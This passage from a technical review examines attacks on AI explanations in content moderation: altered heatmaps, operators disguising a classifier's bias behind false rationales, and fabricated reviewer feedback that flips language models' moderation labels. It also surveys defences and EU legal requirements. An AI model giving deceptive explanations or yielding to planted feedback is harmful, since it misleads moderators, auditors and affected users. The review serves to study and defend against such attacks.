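Experts may also fail to act on a fault that is visible in the explanation. In *Measuring the Impact of AI in the Diagnosis of Hospitalized Patients*, Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues (2023) asked hospital doctors, nurse practitioners and physician assistants in 13 US states to diagnose patients from nine written cases. The possible diagnoses were pneumonia, heart failure and chronic obstructive pulmonary disease. According to the medical news site MDedge, the researchers randomly assigned 226 clinicians to see AI predictions with image-based explanations and 231 to see the predictions alone.

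Clinicians were 4.4 percentage points more accurate with a standard model's predictions and explanations than without AI. Predictions from a systematically biased model lowered their accuracy by 11.3 points, and Jabbour and colleagues found that explanations did not prevent this drop. The explanations highlighted irrelevant information, such as low bone density in patients over 80, according to the University of Michigan's *Clinicians could be fooled by biased AI, despite explanations*.

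These explanations exposed the model's bias, so this was not an explanation-manipulation attack. If clinicians don't act on a fault that the explanation shows them, though, an attacker who hides the fault adds less harm than one might expect. But the clinicians were working from written cases and might have looked more closely at a real patient.

Experts may give heatmaps little weight. *Which explainable AI methods in medical imaging are clinically impactful?*, a systematic review, describes an experiment in which 35 neurosurgeons read 25 brain scans. They were 82.5% accurate alone, 87.7% with AI predictions and 88.5% when they also had heatmaps, but the last increase was not significant. If these surgeons were mostly ignoring the heatmaps, a false one might not have misled them much, although the experiment didn't test that.

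### Where the results conflict

It isn't clear how often a wrong explanation makes people reject correct advice. The logic puzzles suggest it happens often, while the architecture study found no significant difference between a wrong explanation and none.

In *My, my, how can I resist you?*, Spillner, Ringe and colleagues had people guess whether songs had won or lost the Eurovision Song Contest. Some received plausible explanations that had little to do with the AI's actual reasons. They were less likely to follow the AI than people who received no explanation. But in the X-ray study, people agreed with the AI 67.3% of the time when it gave a written explanation, compared with an average of 63.8% in the other conditions.

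The studies disagree partly because they used different comparisons. Comparing a wrong explanation with a correct one measures both the harm of the wrong explanation and the lost benefit of the correct one. To isolate the harm, a study must compare the wrong explanation with no explanation, and the evidence from such comparisons is more limited.

In the X-ray study, heatmaps lowered accuracy by 4.9 points compared with no explanation when a poor heatmap accompanied correct advice or a good one accompanied wrong advice. That figure combines the two cases, so it doesn't show how much harm poor heatmaps caused when the advice was correct.

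The results on trust differ even more. Fan and colleagues' participants rated their trust in wrong answers at about 4.5 out of 7 on average when they relied on the explanation. Park and colleagues' participants rated their trust in wrong verdicts at only 1.97, even when the reasoning was sound. The two studies asked about trust in different ways, but the difference in tasks probably explains much of the gap. Most people have their own opinion about an everyday moral situation, while participants didn't know enough to answer many of the exam questions.

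Moderators can judge some posts unaided but may need help with others. Most can judge "Immigrants are vermin" on their own, so a persuasive explanation would probably have little effect on their verdict. A coded insult in an unfamiliar dialect is more like a hard exam question, because they may have only the explanation to rely on.

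## What this means for content moderation

An altered explanation can change a moderation decision only if a person sees it. *Explainability and Hate Speech* (Calabrese, Neves and colleagues, 2024) reports that social media platforms immediately remove posts that their software flags with high confidence. A moderator sees such a post only if the user who posted it appeals.

A misleading heatmap can help an uploader only if a moderator sees it. Suppose a platform automatically removes anything that scores above 0.95. If a hateful drawing scores 0.99, the platform removes it before anyone looks at the heatmap, which can matter only if the uploader appeals. If the drawing scores 0.80, it may go straight to a moderator, who could see the heatmap before making the first decision.

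Outsiders can learn little about what moderators at large platforms see. ROOST publishes a guide to its free tool Coop, but companies usually keep their review screens and detailed rules internal. Calabrese and colleagues ran their study at Snapchat, and the screen they published shows a substitute policy paragraph because they could not share the real one. They also note that platforms publish the number and type of violations they find, but not how well their moderators perform.

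### Professional moderators and wrong explanations

In that study, 25 Snapchat moderators each judged 2,400 English posts, 800 in each of three conditions. In one, they saw only the post. In another, they also saw the policy rule that the post supposedly broke, which the researchers call a generic explanation. In the third, they saw a structured explanation, which highlights parts of the post and labels the role of each. For "immigrants are parasites", it would mark "immigrants" as the target and "are parasites" as a dehumanising comparison.

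| | Generic explanation | Structured explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Change in time per post | No significant change | 1.34 seconds faster |
| Moderators who became faster | 20% | 36% |
| Moderators who became slower | 28% | 12% |
| Said they used it consistently | 8% | 60% |
| Said they used it only when in doubt | 80% | 32% |
| Said they ignored it | 12% | 8% |

These explanations saved moderators 1.34 seconds per post, or 7.4% of the average time. Most moderators used them, so the format that helps moderators most may also give an attacker the most influence.

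The researchers deliberately included wrong explanations. A tenth of the posts in each condition broke no rule but had an explanation that marked them as violations. Another tenth were hateful but had a wrong explanation, which is the combination an explanation-manipulation attack produces. The researchers created this second group by removing a correct tag from the explanation and adding a false one. In one post, the user calls Muslim countries "full of terrorists" and mentions a trans boyfriend in passing. The false explanation marks the boyfriend as the target.

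Moderators were about as accurate on the hateful posts with wrong explanations as they were without any explanation. With 80 such posts per condition, the 25 moderators made about 2,000 judgements to compare. If the test pooled them all, it would probably have detected a drop of around three percentage points. These wrong explanations therefore seem to have caused few wrong decisions.

That is reassuring, but an attacker would choose different errors. The false tags still pointed to a violation, so they supported the correct label, whereas an uploader wants an explanation that makes the label look mistaken. The researchers also told moderators to judge the post, not the explanation. Explanations were wrong for one post in five, and some moderators noticed and complained. A moderator who almost never sees a bad explanation may be less alert.

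Less experienced people may be easier to mislead. Calabrese and colleagues cite a 2023 experiment by Han Wang and others, which found that wrong explanations could persuade crowdworkers to change their minds about whether a post was hateful. They add that crowdworkers often change such judgements over time anyway.

### People disagree about the reasons

People can give different reasons for the same label, which makes false reasons harder to spot. *Disagreeing Rationales* (Muscato, Chen and colleagues, 2026) studied two collections of posts in which annotators chose a label and marked the words that justified it. The table shows their agreement as Krippendorff's alpha, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the agreement expected by chance.

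| Collection | Annotators per post | Agreement on labels | Agreement on words |
|---|---|---|---|
| HateXplain: 20,000 English posts from Twitter and Gab | 3 | 0.42 | 0.49 |
| HateBRXplain: 7,000 Portuguese comments about Brazilian politicians | 2 experts | 0.75 | 0.62 |

Suppose three moderators all label the invented post about immigrants "hateful". The first marks "vermin", the second marks "vermin" and "drive them out", and the third marks "immigrants" and "vermin". A majority vote keeps only "vermin". Muscato and colleagues argue that this discards real differences in judgement. They also test averages, which would give "vermin" a weight of 1 and the other two phrases a third each.

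This variation gives an attacker cover, because a moderator may put an unexpected highlight down to an ordinary difference of opinion.

Training can reduce the disagreement. In *X-MuTeST*, Rehman, Kasu and colleagues (2026) had three annotators per language mark words in Hindi, Telugu and English posts. Agreement was 61% to 80% at first. After more guidance and a second round, agreement for English reached 0.85 on Fleiss' kappa, another measure that corrects for chance. HateXplain used different posts and measures, so the figures aren't directly comparable. Still, moderators who share a detailed policy may agree on reasons more than HateXplain's annotators did, which would help them notice a false reason.

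### Accurate labels, poor explanations

When Mathew and colleagues introduced HateXplain in 2021, they warned, according to Rehman and colleagues, that an accurate classifier's reasoning may not match human reasoning. This warning concerns plausibility rather than faithfulness.

Hu and Lee (2026), in *HateXScore*, include a test of faithfulness in their measure for written rationales. The score is the average of four parts:

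- **Conclusion** is 1 if the rationale states a verdict.
- **Quotation faithfulness** is the change in the model's score when software masks the words the rationale quotes. For a post the model calls harmless, it is 1 minus that change.
- **Target** is 1 if the rationale names a protected group from a chosen list.
- **Consistency** is 1 for a "hateful" prediction if quotation faithfulness is at least 0.3 and the target is 1.

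Suppose a rationale for the invented post quotes "vermin" and names immigrants as the target. If masking "vermin" lowers the model's score from 0.94 to 0.30, quotation faithfulness is 0.64 and the total is (1 + 0.64 + 1 + 1) / 4 = 0.91. If someone then edits the rationale to quote "our town" instead, and masking those words lowers the score only to 0.93, the label is still "hateful" but the total falls to (1 + 0.01 + 1 + 0) / 4 = 0.50.

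Hu and Lee show the same effect on a real post. When they replaced a quoted insult with a phrase that was not in the post, the total fell from 1.0 to 0.5, although the label stayed the same. The total also fell to 0.5 when they kept the insult but removed the name of the targeted group. These are single worked examples, so they don't show how often the measure would catch a corrupted explanation.

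A careful attacker could probably get around the measure by quoting more words. If the rationale quotes "Immigrants are vermin", masking the quotation lowers the score whether the model relied on "immigrants" or on "vermin". The measure gives no credit for quoting the entire post, but it doesn't otherwise penalise long quotations.

Hu and Lee also had three people rate 600 rationales. The software agreed with them about as well as they agreed with one another. However, the raters judged by reading whether a quotation had influenced the prediction, and as Jacovi and Goldberg argue, reading can't establish that. The agreement is better evidence that the measure tracks what people find convincing than that it tracks what influenced the prediction.

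The results for seven language models support the older warning about accuracy. On HateCheck, a set of test posts, Mistral-7B labelled 85% correctly and Qwen-7B 83%, but their average quotation faithfulness was 0.16 and 0.63 respectively. A platform that compared only the models' accuracy would see almost no difference.

### Explaining before deciding

A platform might have a model explain before it decides, in the hope of getting more trustworthy reasons. For hateful memes, this used to make the labels worse. *ExPO-HM* (Mei, Sun and colleagues, 2025) reports the first explain-first system to beat models that give the label directly. The table shows F1 scores, which penalise both missed hateful memes and false alarms, for four systems on three collections of memes. All four use the same 7-billion-parameter model.

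| System | HatefulMemes | MAMI | PrideMM |
|---|---|---|---|
| Label only, ordinary training | 75.0 | 78.1 | 75.6 |
| Label only, best earlier system | 80.2 | 81.0 | 77.8 |
| Explain first, standard reinforcement learning | 74.5 | 76.8 | 73.2 |
| Explain first, ExPO-HM | 81.1 | 82.3 | 78.7 |

The training imitates that of human moderators. The model first learns from a policy manual, then practises identifying the type of attack and the target, and only later decides between "hateful" and "harmless". It also earns a reward when its explanation leads to a confident, correct answer. The researchers measure confidence by entropy,

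H = −Σ p(d) log p(d),

where p(d) is the probability of each possible answer d once the explanation is complete. If the model gives "hateful" a probability of 0.99, H is about 0.06. At 0.70, it is about 0.61. On HatefulMemes, the average was 0.03 for ExPO-HM and 0.26 for standard reinforcement learning.

Low entropy doesn't prove that the explanation produced the answer, because the meme is still part of the model's input when it generates the answer. Human raters found that ExPO-HM's decisions always followed from its explanations, and rated those explanations 2.2 out of 4 for helpfulness, compared with 1.6 for the standard method's. Both ratings measure something closer to plausibility than to faithfulness.

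### An uploader gets a correct removal overturned

Suppose an uploader alters the rat drawing so that the heatmap highlights the suitcase, and the platform removes the drawing. The uploader appeals and says the drawing is about a filthy hotel. The moderator sees the suitcase highlighted, concludes that the model misread a joke about travel, and restores the drawing.

Mistakes caused by altered explanations would be hard to notice in overall error rates. Suppose, for example, that moderators review 10,000 correctly flagged posts and normally restore 3% of them by mistake, or 300 posts. If 5% of the posts had altered explanations and moderators wrongly restored 12% of those, the total would rise to 345, or 3.45%.

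| Explanation | Posts | Wrongly restored | Errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 9,500 | 3% | 285 |
| Altered | 500 | 12% | 60 |
| All | 10,000 | 3.45% | 345 |

The attack quadruples the uploaders' chance of getting a post back, but raises the overall error rate by less than half a percentage point. It adds 45 errors, an increase of 15%, and leaves the model's accuracy unchanged. If an auditor rechecked 400 random decisions, the expected number of errors would rise from 12 to about 14, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Even if the platform rechecked all 10,000 posts in each of two successive months, a difference of this size would fall just short of the usual threshold for statistical significance.

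The 12% is an assumption, and the result depends heavily on it. The Snapchat moderators showed no sign of such a large effect, although the wrong explanations they saw still supported the correct label. If moderators restored only 4% of the altered posts, there would be 305 errors in total. The effect would probably be larger for coded insults and when uploaders can try several versions of the same picture.

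### An operator hides reliance on group mentions

Suppose the classifier depends on the word "immigrants", but its operator has arranged for the explanation to highlight "vermin". A moderator who confirms the removal of a post that contains both words won't discover the fault. It harms people who write posts such as "Immigrants run the bakery on our street", which the classifier may also remove.

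The bakery post contains no insult, so the operator has nothing convincing to highlight. If the explanation highlights "bakery", the moderator will probably restore the post and attribute the flag to a random error. Highlighting "immigrants", the word that actually caused the flag, would have revealed a pattern after a few such posts. The operator can therefore hide the pattern even if moderators overturn the bad decisions, as long as they misunderstand why the model made them.

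Wang, Jobanputra and colleagues (2025), in *Bridging Fairness and Explainability*, tested whether ordinary explanations can reveal this kind of bias. They took comments without slurs that mention race, gender or religion. In each comment, they replaced the group with another and recorded how much the model's score changed. They then checked whether explanations gave group words more weight when that change was large.

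Some explanation methods did this much better than others. With BERT on comments about race, the correlation was 0.62 for occlusion, which removes one word at a time, and 0.66 for a version of occlusion that ignores whether a word raises or lowers the score. It was 0.21 for a form of SHAP and 0.06 for one way of averaging gradients. With Qwen3-4B, a larger language model, the highest correlation was only 0.32.

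Good performance on a standard faithfulness test did not predict success at finding bias. With BERT, the occlusion version with the 0.66 correlation scored 0.79 on a deletion test. Another method, DecompX, scored much higher on that test, at 16.08, but had a correlation of only 0.40. Wang and colleagues suggest this is partly because deletion tests consider every word, while their bias measure looks only at the words that name a group.

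They also trained models with a penalty for giving weight to group words, much like the one Dimanov and colleagues used to hide a sensitive feature. For race bias in BERT, attention-based explanations then became much worse at revealing biased predictions, but occlusion and several gradient methods still worked.

This doesn't show that those methods would expose a dishonest operator. Wang and colleagues tuned the penalty to make the models fairer, but it could also be tuned to fool a particular explanation tool. Occlusion also queries the model with altered copies of a post, and Slack and colleagues' attack on LIME and SHAP worked by recognising altered inputs of this kind.

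Explanations were less useful for choosing between models. Wang and colleagues ranked several models by the average weight their explanations gave to group words, then compared the ranking with the models' measured unfairness on new comments. No explanation method consistently did as well as swapping the groups in a validation set. The researchers think this is because training a model to be fairer can also change how its explanations distribute weight, which makes comparisons between models unreliable.

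Asking a language model to spot the bias did not work well either. Qwen3-4B judged only 86 of its own 4,000 predictions to be biased, and swapping the group changed those 86 less than it changed the rest. GPT-OSS-120B did better, but still worse than a simple rule based on gradients.

### A false reason reaches the user

A false explanation can also end up in the message that tells a user why a platform removed their post. Article 17 of the European Union's Digital Services Act, a 2022 law on online services, requires hosting services to give reasons when they restrict a user's content, payments, service or account because content is illegal or breaks their terms. The Act's definition of content moderation covers both automated and human work.

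As Husovec (2024), in *Fair Moderation Process*, sets out, the statement must include:

- the type of restriction and, where relevant, how long and where it applies;
- the "facts and circumstances relied on in taking the decision";
- where relevant, how the service used automated means;
- the law or term that the content broke, and why;
- how the user can challenge the decision.

The statement must also be clear and as specific as reasonably possible, so that the user can effectively use their right to appeal. The law allows software to write the statement, and Husovec expects larger platforms to rely on this more. Services don't have to provide a statement for deceptive bulk advertising, or when they have no electronic contact details for the user. Separate rules apply to orders from national authorities.

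Article 17 doesn't explicitly require an explanation to be faithful to a model. Its closest requirement is to state the facts relied on. If software removed the invented post because of the word "immigrants", with no person involved, a statement that it relied on "vermin" would arguably be false. But Husovec gives a more modest example of such a fact, namely whether the decision followed a user's report or the platform's own investigation.

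The requirement protects even less once a moderator confirms the removal. The moderator may have relied on the word "vermin", in which case the statement describes the moderator's reasons correctly but omits the classifier's. The explanation of the broken rule can also be sound whatever the classifier used, because it only has to justify the decision. A platform could therefore send accurate notices for years while its classifier flagged posts for the wrong reason.

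A notice that gives the wrong reason for a removal can harm the platform or the user. A user told that "our town" was the problem may change those words and post the insult again, or may appeal, arguing that "our town" is harmless. The user would be right about that, and a moderator who checks only the stated reason might restore a hateful post. A user whose harmless post was removed would also waste the appeal if it addressed a reason the platform never used.

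Article 20, *Internal complaint-handling system*, gives users of online platforms at least six months to complain about removals, reduced visibility, lost payments and suspensions. Platforms must handle these complaints in a timely, non-discriminatory, diligent and non-arbitrary way, according to the copy of the law in Prighter's *Due Diligence obligations for a transparent and safe online environment*. Under Article 20(6), qualified staff must supervise the decisions, and platforms may not make them solely by automated means.

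The law requires people to be involved in handling complaints, but it doesn't specify what they must see. If the second moderator sees the same altered heatmap as the first, the appeal may repeat the mistake. A diligent review arguably has to include an independent look at the post, but Article 20 doesn't explicitly require anyone to test the explanation.

The right to complain also does little to correct the opposite mistake, when a moderator wrongly restores a hateful post. Someone who reported the post can challenge the platform's decision not to act. But if only the classifier flagged it, there may be nobody who both knows about the decision and has a reason to complain.

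### A false reason enters the training data

Some hate-speech classifiers learn from the words people mark as well as from the labels. A platform that reused explanations its moderators had approved could therefore train the next model on false reasons. Rehman and colleagues' method shows how this could happen. In the first stage of training, they add a penalty

L_att = −Σ Rᵢ log aᵢ,

where Rᵢ is 1 if an annotator marked word i and 0 otherwise, and aᵢ is the model's attention on that word. This penalty makes up 30% of the total loss, and the usual penalty for wrong labels makes up the rest.

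Suppose the model gives 0.60 of its attention to "vermin" and 0.05 to "town". If someone marks "vermin" in the training data, the penalty is 0.51. If an altered explanation leads them to mark "town" instead, the penalty is 3.00, and training reduces it by moving attention to "town". The label is correct in both cases, so checking for wrong labels would not find the problem.

In this way, an attack that at first changed only what a moderator saw could change what a later model relies on. A few false marks among thousands would probably have little effect. Attention is also only a rough guide to what a model uses. The risk is greater if the false marks follow a pattern, such as always highlighting a group's name. In the second stage of Rehman and colleagues' training, the model's own explanation scores replace the human marks, so a false reason learned in the first stage could reinforce itself.

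### False feedback that does change the label

Some moderation systems show a reviewer's comments to the model and ask it to reconsider. An attacker can manipulate the model by faking such a comment. Lu, Liu and colleagues tested this in August 2026 in *Whitewashing Hate, Smearing Harmless Content*. A language model labelled a post, received a fabricated reviewer comment arguing for the wrong label, and then decided again. Unlike an explanation-manipulation attack, this one succeeds only if the prediction changes.

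They used four kinds of comment: a plain contradiction, a shifted standard for what counts as hateful, a misleading reason specific to the post, and a combination of the last two. The table shows accuracy on two collections of posts, before the feedback and after whichever kind of comment lowered it most.

| Model | SBIC, before | SBIC, after | IHC, before | IHC, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.1 | 83.9% | 63.4% | 76.2% | 52.7% |
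| Gemini 2.5 | 84.8% | 43.7% | 76.5% | 32.4% |
| Qwen3-8B | 75.9% | 22.3% | 64.7% | 29.5% |
| Gemma4-E4B | 78.3% | 45.1% | 71.7% | 42.5% |

GPT-5.1 and Gemini 2.5 started with almost the same accuracy on SBIC, but misleading feedback reduced Gemini's accuracy about twice as much. Accuracy on ordinary posts is therefore a poor guide to how easily feedback can mislead a model. These results are a worst case because every comment argued for the wrong answer, while real reviewers are often right.

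Misleading reasons usually lowered accuracy more than contradiction alone. On SBIC, a plain contradiction lowered Gemma4-E4B's accuracy from 78% to 74%, while a false reason lowered it to 47%. Gemini was more sensitive to a shifted standard.

Most of the models were easier to push towards "hateful" than towards "normal". On SBIC, the feedback reversed 57% of correct "normal" labels and 21% of correct "hateful" ones, averaged over the four kinds of comment and the two smaller models in the table. Llama-3.1-8B was easier to push towards "normal". An attacker could therefore use false feedback to get harmless posts removed or to keep hateful ones up, and which is easier depends on the model.

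A neutral request to look again did not restore accuracy. GPT-5.1's accuracy fell further, and Qwen3-8B's, already very low, fell slightly.

The two attacks could also work together. A moderator who sees the suitcase highlighted might write, in good faith, that the drawing is about travel. If the system passes that comment back to the model, the model may change its correct label to "normal". Lu and colleagues did not test this sequence; they wrote the false feedback themselves with the help of GPT-5.1.

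## Defences and safer review procedures

A defence that stops an uploader may be useless against a dishonest operator, who can switch it off. Before choosing a defence, platforms therefore need to know which attacker they are worried about, how much the defence reduces accuracy, and how much computing time or moderators' attention it requires.

### Smoothing the explanation

Pixel attacks on gradient heatmaps work because the gradient can change abruptly between two nearly identical pictures. Dombrowski and colleagues propose computing the heatmap on a smoothed copy of the network, in which softplus with a small β replaces every ReLU. They found that a β of about 1 works well. The original network still makes the predictions, so labels and scores stay the same.

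In the max example, the plain gradient flips from (1, 0) to (0, 1) between the two points. With β = 1, the gradient is about (0.505, 0.495) at the first point and (0.495, 0.505) at the second, so the explanation barely changes.

SmoothGrad has a similar effect. Dombrowski and colleagues prove that, for a one-layer network, averaging the gradient over noise with a particular bell-shaped distribution gives exactly the softplus gradient. Adding such noise to the difference x₁ − x₂, which is 0.02 at the first point, leaves x₁ as the larger input in 50.5% of the noisy copies. The gradient is (1, 0) in those copies and (0, 1) in the others, so the average is again (0.505, 0.495).

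To see whether smoothing undoes an attack, they recomputed the heatmaps of altered pictures with smaller and smaller values of β. The original heatmaps reappeared for all the explanation methods they had attacked, and adding more noise in SmoothGrad had the same effect. They present these results as correlation curves and example pictures, and don't state for what share of altered pictures a platform could expect to repair the heatmap.

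An attacker who knows about the smoothing can target the smoothed heatmap directly. Dombrowski and colleagues ran 100 such attacks on gradient and LRP heatmaps. The resulting heatmaps usually resembled the attacker's target less than without smoothing, even though the attacks changed the images as much or slightly more. Softplus smoothing and SmoothGrad gave similar protection, but softplus needs only one forward and backward pass, while SmoothGrad typically needs 10 to 50.

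However, the smoothed copy is a different function from the model. At (1, 0.98), the model outputs 1 and the copy outputs about 1.68. A stable heatmap can also be unfaithful, as Kiourti and colleagues found for SmoothGrad. A heatmap that always highlighted the centre of the picture would be stable but useless to a reviewer.

Noppel and Wressnegger point out that defences which hold explanations steady also help a different kind of attacker, one who wants to change the label but keep the explanation. Suppose an uploader alters the drawing of rats so that the model labels it "not hateful". If the heatmap still highlights the rats, it gives the reviewer no hint that anything has changed.

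Smoothing is also a poor fit for text, because a word cannot be changed by a tiny amount. Baniecki and Biecek list language-specific attacks among those without a clear defence. They do describe one alternative for text, by La Malfa and others, which looks for a smallest set of words that is enough to keep the label the same even if similar words replace the rest. For the invented post, that set might be "immigrants" and "vermin". Replacing "town" with a synonym then could not change the label, so a reviewer would have a good reason to ignore "town".

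### Training a smoother network

A developer can also make the model itself smoother. *Efficient Training of Low-Curvature Neural Networks* (Srinivas, Lakkaraju and colleagues, 2022) measures curvature as the size of the model's second derivatives divided by the size of its gradient. If the input moves a small distance ε, the relative change in the gradient is at most about ε times the curvature.

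One defence gives each softplus layer its own β, learned during training, and adds a penalty for large β values. It also limits how far the other layers can stretch their inputs. The table shows results for an image classifier on CIFAR-100, a set of small pictures in 100 classes. Weight decay keeps the weights small, and adversarial training uses pictures altered to change the classifier's predicted label.

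| Training method | Average curvature | Accuracy | Seconds per pass through the data |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 271 | 77.4% | 100 |
| Softplus and weight decay | 70 | 77.4% | 100 |
| Low curvature | 70 | 77.3% | 160 |
| Low curvature and a penalty on large gradients | 25 | 77.3% | 350 |
| Adversarial training | 64 | 77.0% | 500 |

At the average curvature, a step of 0.01 could change the ordinary network's gradient by up to 2.7 times its length. For the network with the lowest curvature, the limit is about a quarter of the gradient's length. Lowering the curvature this much barely reduces accuracy but makes training three and a half times slower. The low-curvature method on its own looks less impressive, because softplus with weight decay reached almost the same curvature without extra training time.

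Srinivas and colleagues tested their network's gradients with random noise and found them roughly ten times more stable than an ordinary network's. The benefit under attack could be smaller, because an attacker would search for the worst direction instead of a random one. Their method doesn't cover self-attention, which CLIP's image networks and most language models use. A platform that downloads a finished classifier would have to retrain it to use the method.

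Other training methods penalise unstable explanations more directly. Noppel and Wressnegger describe one, ATEX, that avoids some of the usual computation by using the fact that the prediction and the explanation change fastest in perpendicular directions. Ghorbani and colleagues exploited the same fact in their attack.

Some methods guarantee a limit on how much an explanation can change when the input changes slightly. For a ReLU network, software can estimate how far an input can move before it crosses a kink, and the gradient stays constant within that distance. At (1, 0.98) in the max example, the distance is about 0.014. The second point is 0.028 away, so the guarantee correctly does not cover it. This guarantee applies only to plain gradients. Another, based on random noise, limits with high probability how much the list of the most important features can change. Noppel and Wressnegger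 treat extending such guarantees to other explanation methods as an open problem.

### Ignoring directions that real data never take

Smoothing doesn't help when someone has altered the model to give false explanations. For that case, Anders and colleagues propose discarding the part of an explanation that points in directions in which real data never vary.

The invented bank example shows how this works. Tax is always 0.4 times income, so applicants' data cannot vary along the direction (0, 0.4, −1), where the entries are gender, income and tax. The bank's original weights are (0.9, 0.1, 0) and its disguised weights are (0.9, 400.1, −1,000). After removing the part along that direction, both become roughly (0.9, 0.086, 0.034), so the disguise no longer hides that gender has by far the largest weight.

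With pictures, the auditor has to estimate the directions. For two collections of very simple pictures, Anders and colleagues took each picture's nearest neighbours in the training data and fitted a flat surface through them. CIFAR-10 pictures were too far apart for this, so they trained an autoencoder, a network that compresses pictures and reconstructs them, and used the directions in which its reconstructions varied. This took about 48 hours on four graphics processors.

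After the projection, the original and manipulated models gave very similar heatmaps. The researchers also trained a model to manipulate the projected heatmaps directly, but the results were much further from the target than in attacks on ordinary heatmaps. They leave text to future work.

An auditor would need trustworthy data, since an operator who supplied the data could influence which directions appear in it.

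### Realistic probes

Slack and colleagues' attack detects the unrealistic altered copies of an item that LIME and SHAP send to a model, so the obvious remedy is to send more realistic copies. Baniecki and Biecek's survey describes several ways to do this: sampling near the item, letting the user rule out impossible combinations of feature values, and generating copies with a model of the data. The survey reports that each made the explanations harder to manipulate. A large difference between an ordinary explanation and one based on realistic copies can also reveal the attack.

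For text, software could fill the gaps in LIME's fragments with plausible words, so that each copy reads like a real post. The protection would depend on the quality of the generator, because an attacker could train a detector on its output too. Realistic copies would also rarely separate two features that nearly always occur together, so they would provide little evidence of which one the model uses.

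Standard quality scores for explanations may miss this attack. *Evaluating the Ability of Explanations to Disambiguate Models in a Rashomon Set* (2026) replicates the attack and compares two scores, AXE and PGI. AXE always rated the correct explanation above the false ones, but PGI sometimes failed to. PGI measures how perturbing the important features changes the prediction, so the attack can probably detect PGI's test inputs as well.

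### Comparing several explanation tools

Most attacks target one explanation method, so a platform can average the results of several. If four methods each give "vermin" a score of 0.6 and an attack reduces one score to zero, the average falls only to 0.45. Baniecki and Biecek report that Rieger and Hansen's version of this defence kept averaged heatmaps close to the originals when an attacker targeted one of the methods.

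Noppel and Wressnegger note that attacks can transfer between explanation methods of the same family, and that an attacker can aim for this, as with some of the altered models described earlier. A platform would therefore do better to combine methods that work differently, such as a gradient method and one that removes words. It could also keep its choice of methods secret, since the attack built for LIME did not fool SHAP.

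Since tools often disagree about untouched models too, disagreement is mainly useful as a way to choose posts for a closer look.

### Checking explanations against decisions

An auditor who can't inspect a model's internals can still check whether its explanations are consistent with its decisions. Schneider, Meske and Vlachos (2020), in *Deceptive AI Explanations*, prove that a simple version of this check works for explanations that hide certain words. If two texts differ only in a word that the explanations treat as irrelevant, and the system gives them different labels, the explanations must be false. For example, a platform can't truthfully claim that group names don't affect its decisions if it removes "Immigrants run the bakery on our street" and keeps the same sentence about bankers.

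Such pairs may not exist in the data, so Schneider and colleagues also tested a statistical check. They trained 35 stand-in models to imitate a system's decisions and computed each one's explanations. They then checked whether the system's explanations differed from the stand-ins' explanations by more than those differed from one another.

In tests on film reviews, this method reliably detected even small omissions. When the deceiver instead multiplied each word's score by a random factor, the method caught every case only once the changes reached up to 80% in either direction. A different detector, trained on labelled examples of honest and deceptive explanations, was rarely more than 60% accurate for very small deceptions, where guessing would give 50%, but exceeded 90% for larger ones.

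The deceptions were simple edits to Grad-CAM scores, and a deceiver who optimised against the check would probably evade it more often. The auditor also has to guess roughly what kind of model the system uses. Schneider and colleagues prove that some consistent lies are undetectable without outside knowledge. For example, someone who doesn't know what cats and dogs are can't catch a system that always swaps the two names and gives matching explanations. They recommend laws that give auditors access to the model itself.

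### The bouncer problem

*The Bouncer Problem* (Le Merrer and Trédan, 2019), the first version of their 2020 article on remote explanations, compares a dishonest service to a nightclub bouncer who turns someone away because of their skin colour but blames their shoes. The person knows that they are wearing those shoes and didn't get in, but can't tell whether the shoes were the reason.

A dishonest service can do the same with software. It makes the real decision with a biased model, finds an acceptable model that gives the same answer for this one person, and explains that model instead. Such models are easy to find. When there are only two possible answers, reversing every answer of an acceptable model produces another acceptable model, so half of all acceptable models match any single decision. A user cannot detect this attack from one explanation.

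More queries can expose an explanation that hides features used in the decision. The user needs to find two applicants who differ only in the hidden features but get different decisions. Le Merrer and Trédan measured how common such pairs are with 30 neural networks trained on the German Credit data. When they replaced test applicants' values for four sensitive features (employment, sex/marital status, age, and being a foreigner) with those of other real applicants, 4.25% of decisions changed, compared with only 0.27% when they replaced sex/marital status alone.

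If a fraction p of pairs would expose the service, the chance that n random pairs all fail to do so is (1 − p)ⁿ. At the rates Le Merrer and Trédan measured, a tester would need about 107 pairs for 99% confidence when changing all four features, and about 1,700 when changing only sex and marital status. They put the number needed for 99% confidence at between 160 and 2,555, but those figures correspond to 99.9% confidence.

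A few thousand pairs are too many for someone whose post has just disappeared, and a service could block users who send so many queries. They seem manageable for a regulator with a right to test the system. The evidence of bias comes entirely from the service's decisions, so its explanations add nothing. Detecting rarer discrimination would require more pairs, and a test that finds no discrimination doesn't prove that the service is fair.

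### Proving how an explanation was made

Le Merrer and Trédan suggest cryptography as a way forward, and Yadav, Laufer and colleagues (2025), in *ExpProof*, built a system of that kind for LIME. It lets an operator keep its model secret while proving that it computed an explanation in the declared way:

1. The operator publishes a commitment to the model's weights. This is a short code that fixes the weights without revealing them, like a sealed envelope. The operator also commits to a random number.
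2. The user submits an item with a random number of their own. The two numbers together determine which altered copies LIME uses, so the operator can't pick copies that give a convenient explanation.
3. The operator returns the prediction, the explanation and a zero-knowledge proof. The proof shows that the committed weights and the declared LIME procedure produced the explanation, without revealing anything else about the weights.
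4. The user's software checks the proof.

Repeating all of LIME's calculations inside a proof would be slow, so the system checks only that the weighted sum LIME found is close enough to the best one.

Yadav and colleagues tested this on three sets of financial and census data. For neural networks and standard LIME, producing a proof took up to 1.5 minutes on a server with 64 processors, while checking it took about 0.12 seconds. Each proof was at most 13 kilobytes. Rounding the networks' weights to make them suitable for proofs reduced accuracy by about 1%. A variant of LIME that starts from the nearest point with a different label took nearly five minutes per proof.

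The networks, with only two layers of 16 units, were far smaller than a modern moderation model. Even at that size, a server making one proof at a time, at 1.5 minutes each, would produce only 960 a day. A platform could perhaps generate proofs for a sample of appeals, but not for every flagged post.

The proof would stop the dishonest bouncer, because the operator couldn't explain a stand-in model instead of the committed one. It would also expose anyone who changed the LIME scores on their way to the user. But Yadav and colleagues acknowledge that it can't stop an operator who trains the committed model to give harmless-looking explanations, because the proof would correctly confirm that LIME had described that model. A single network that imitated Slack and colleagues' combination of a biased and a harmless model would presumably pass too. Preventing this requires a further proof of how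 the operator trained the model.

A correctly calculated LIME explanation can still be unfaithful to the model. The system offers no comparable assurance for a written rationale, because there is no agreed calculation to verify.

### When there is no single right explanation

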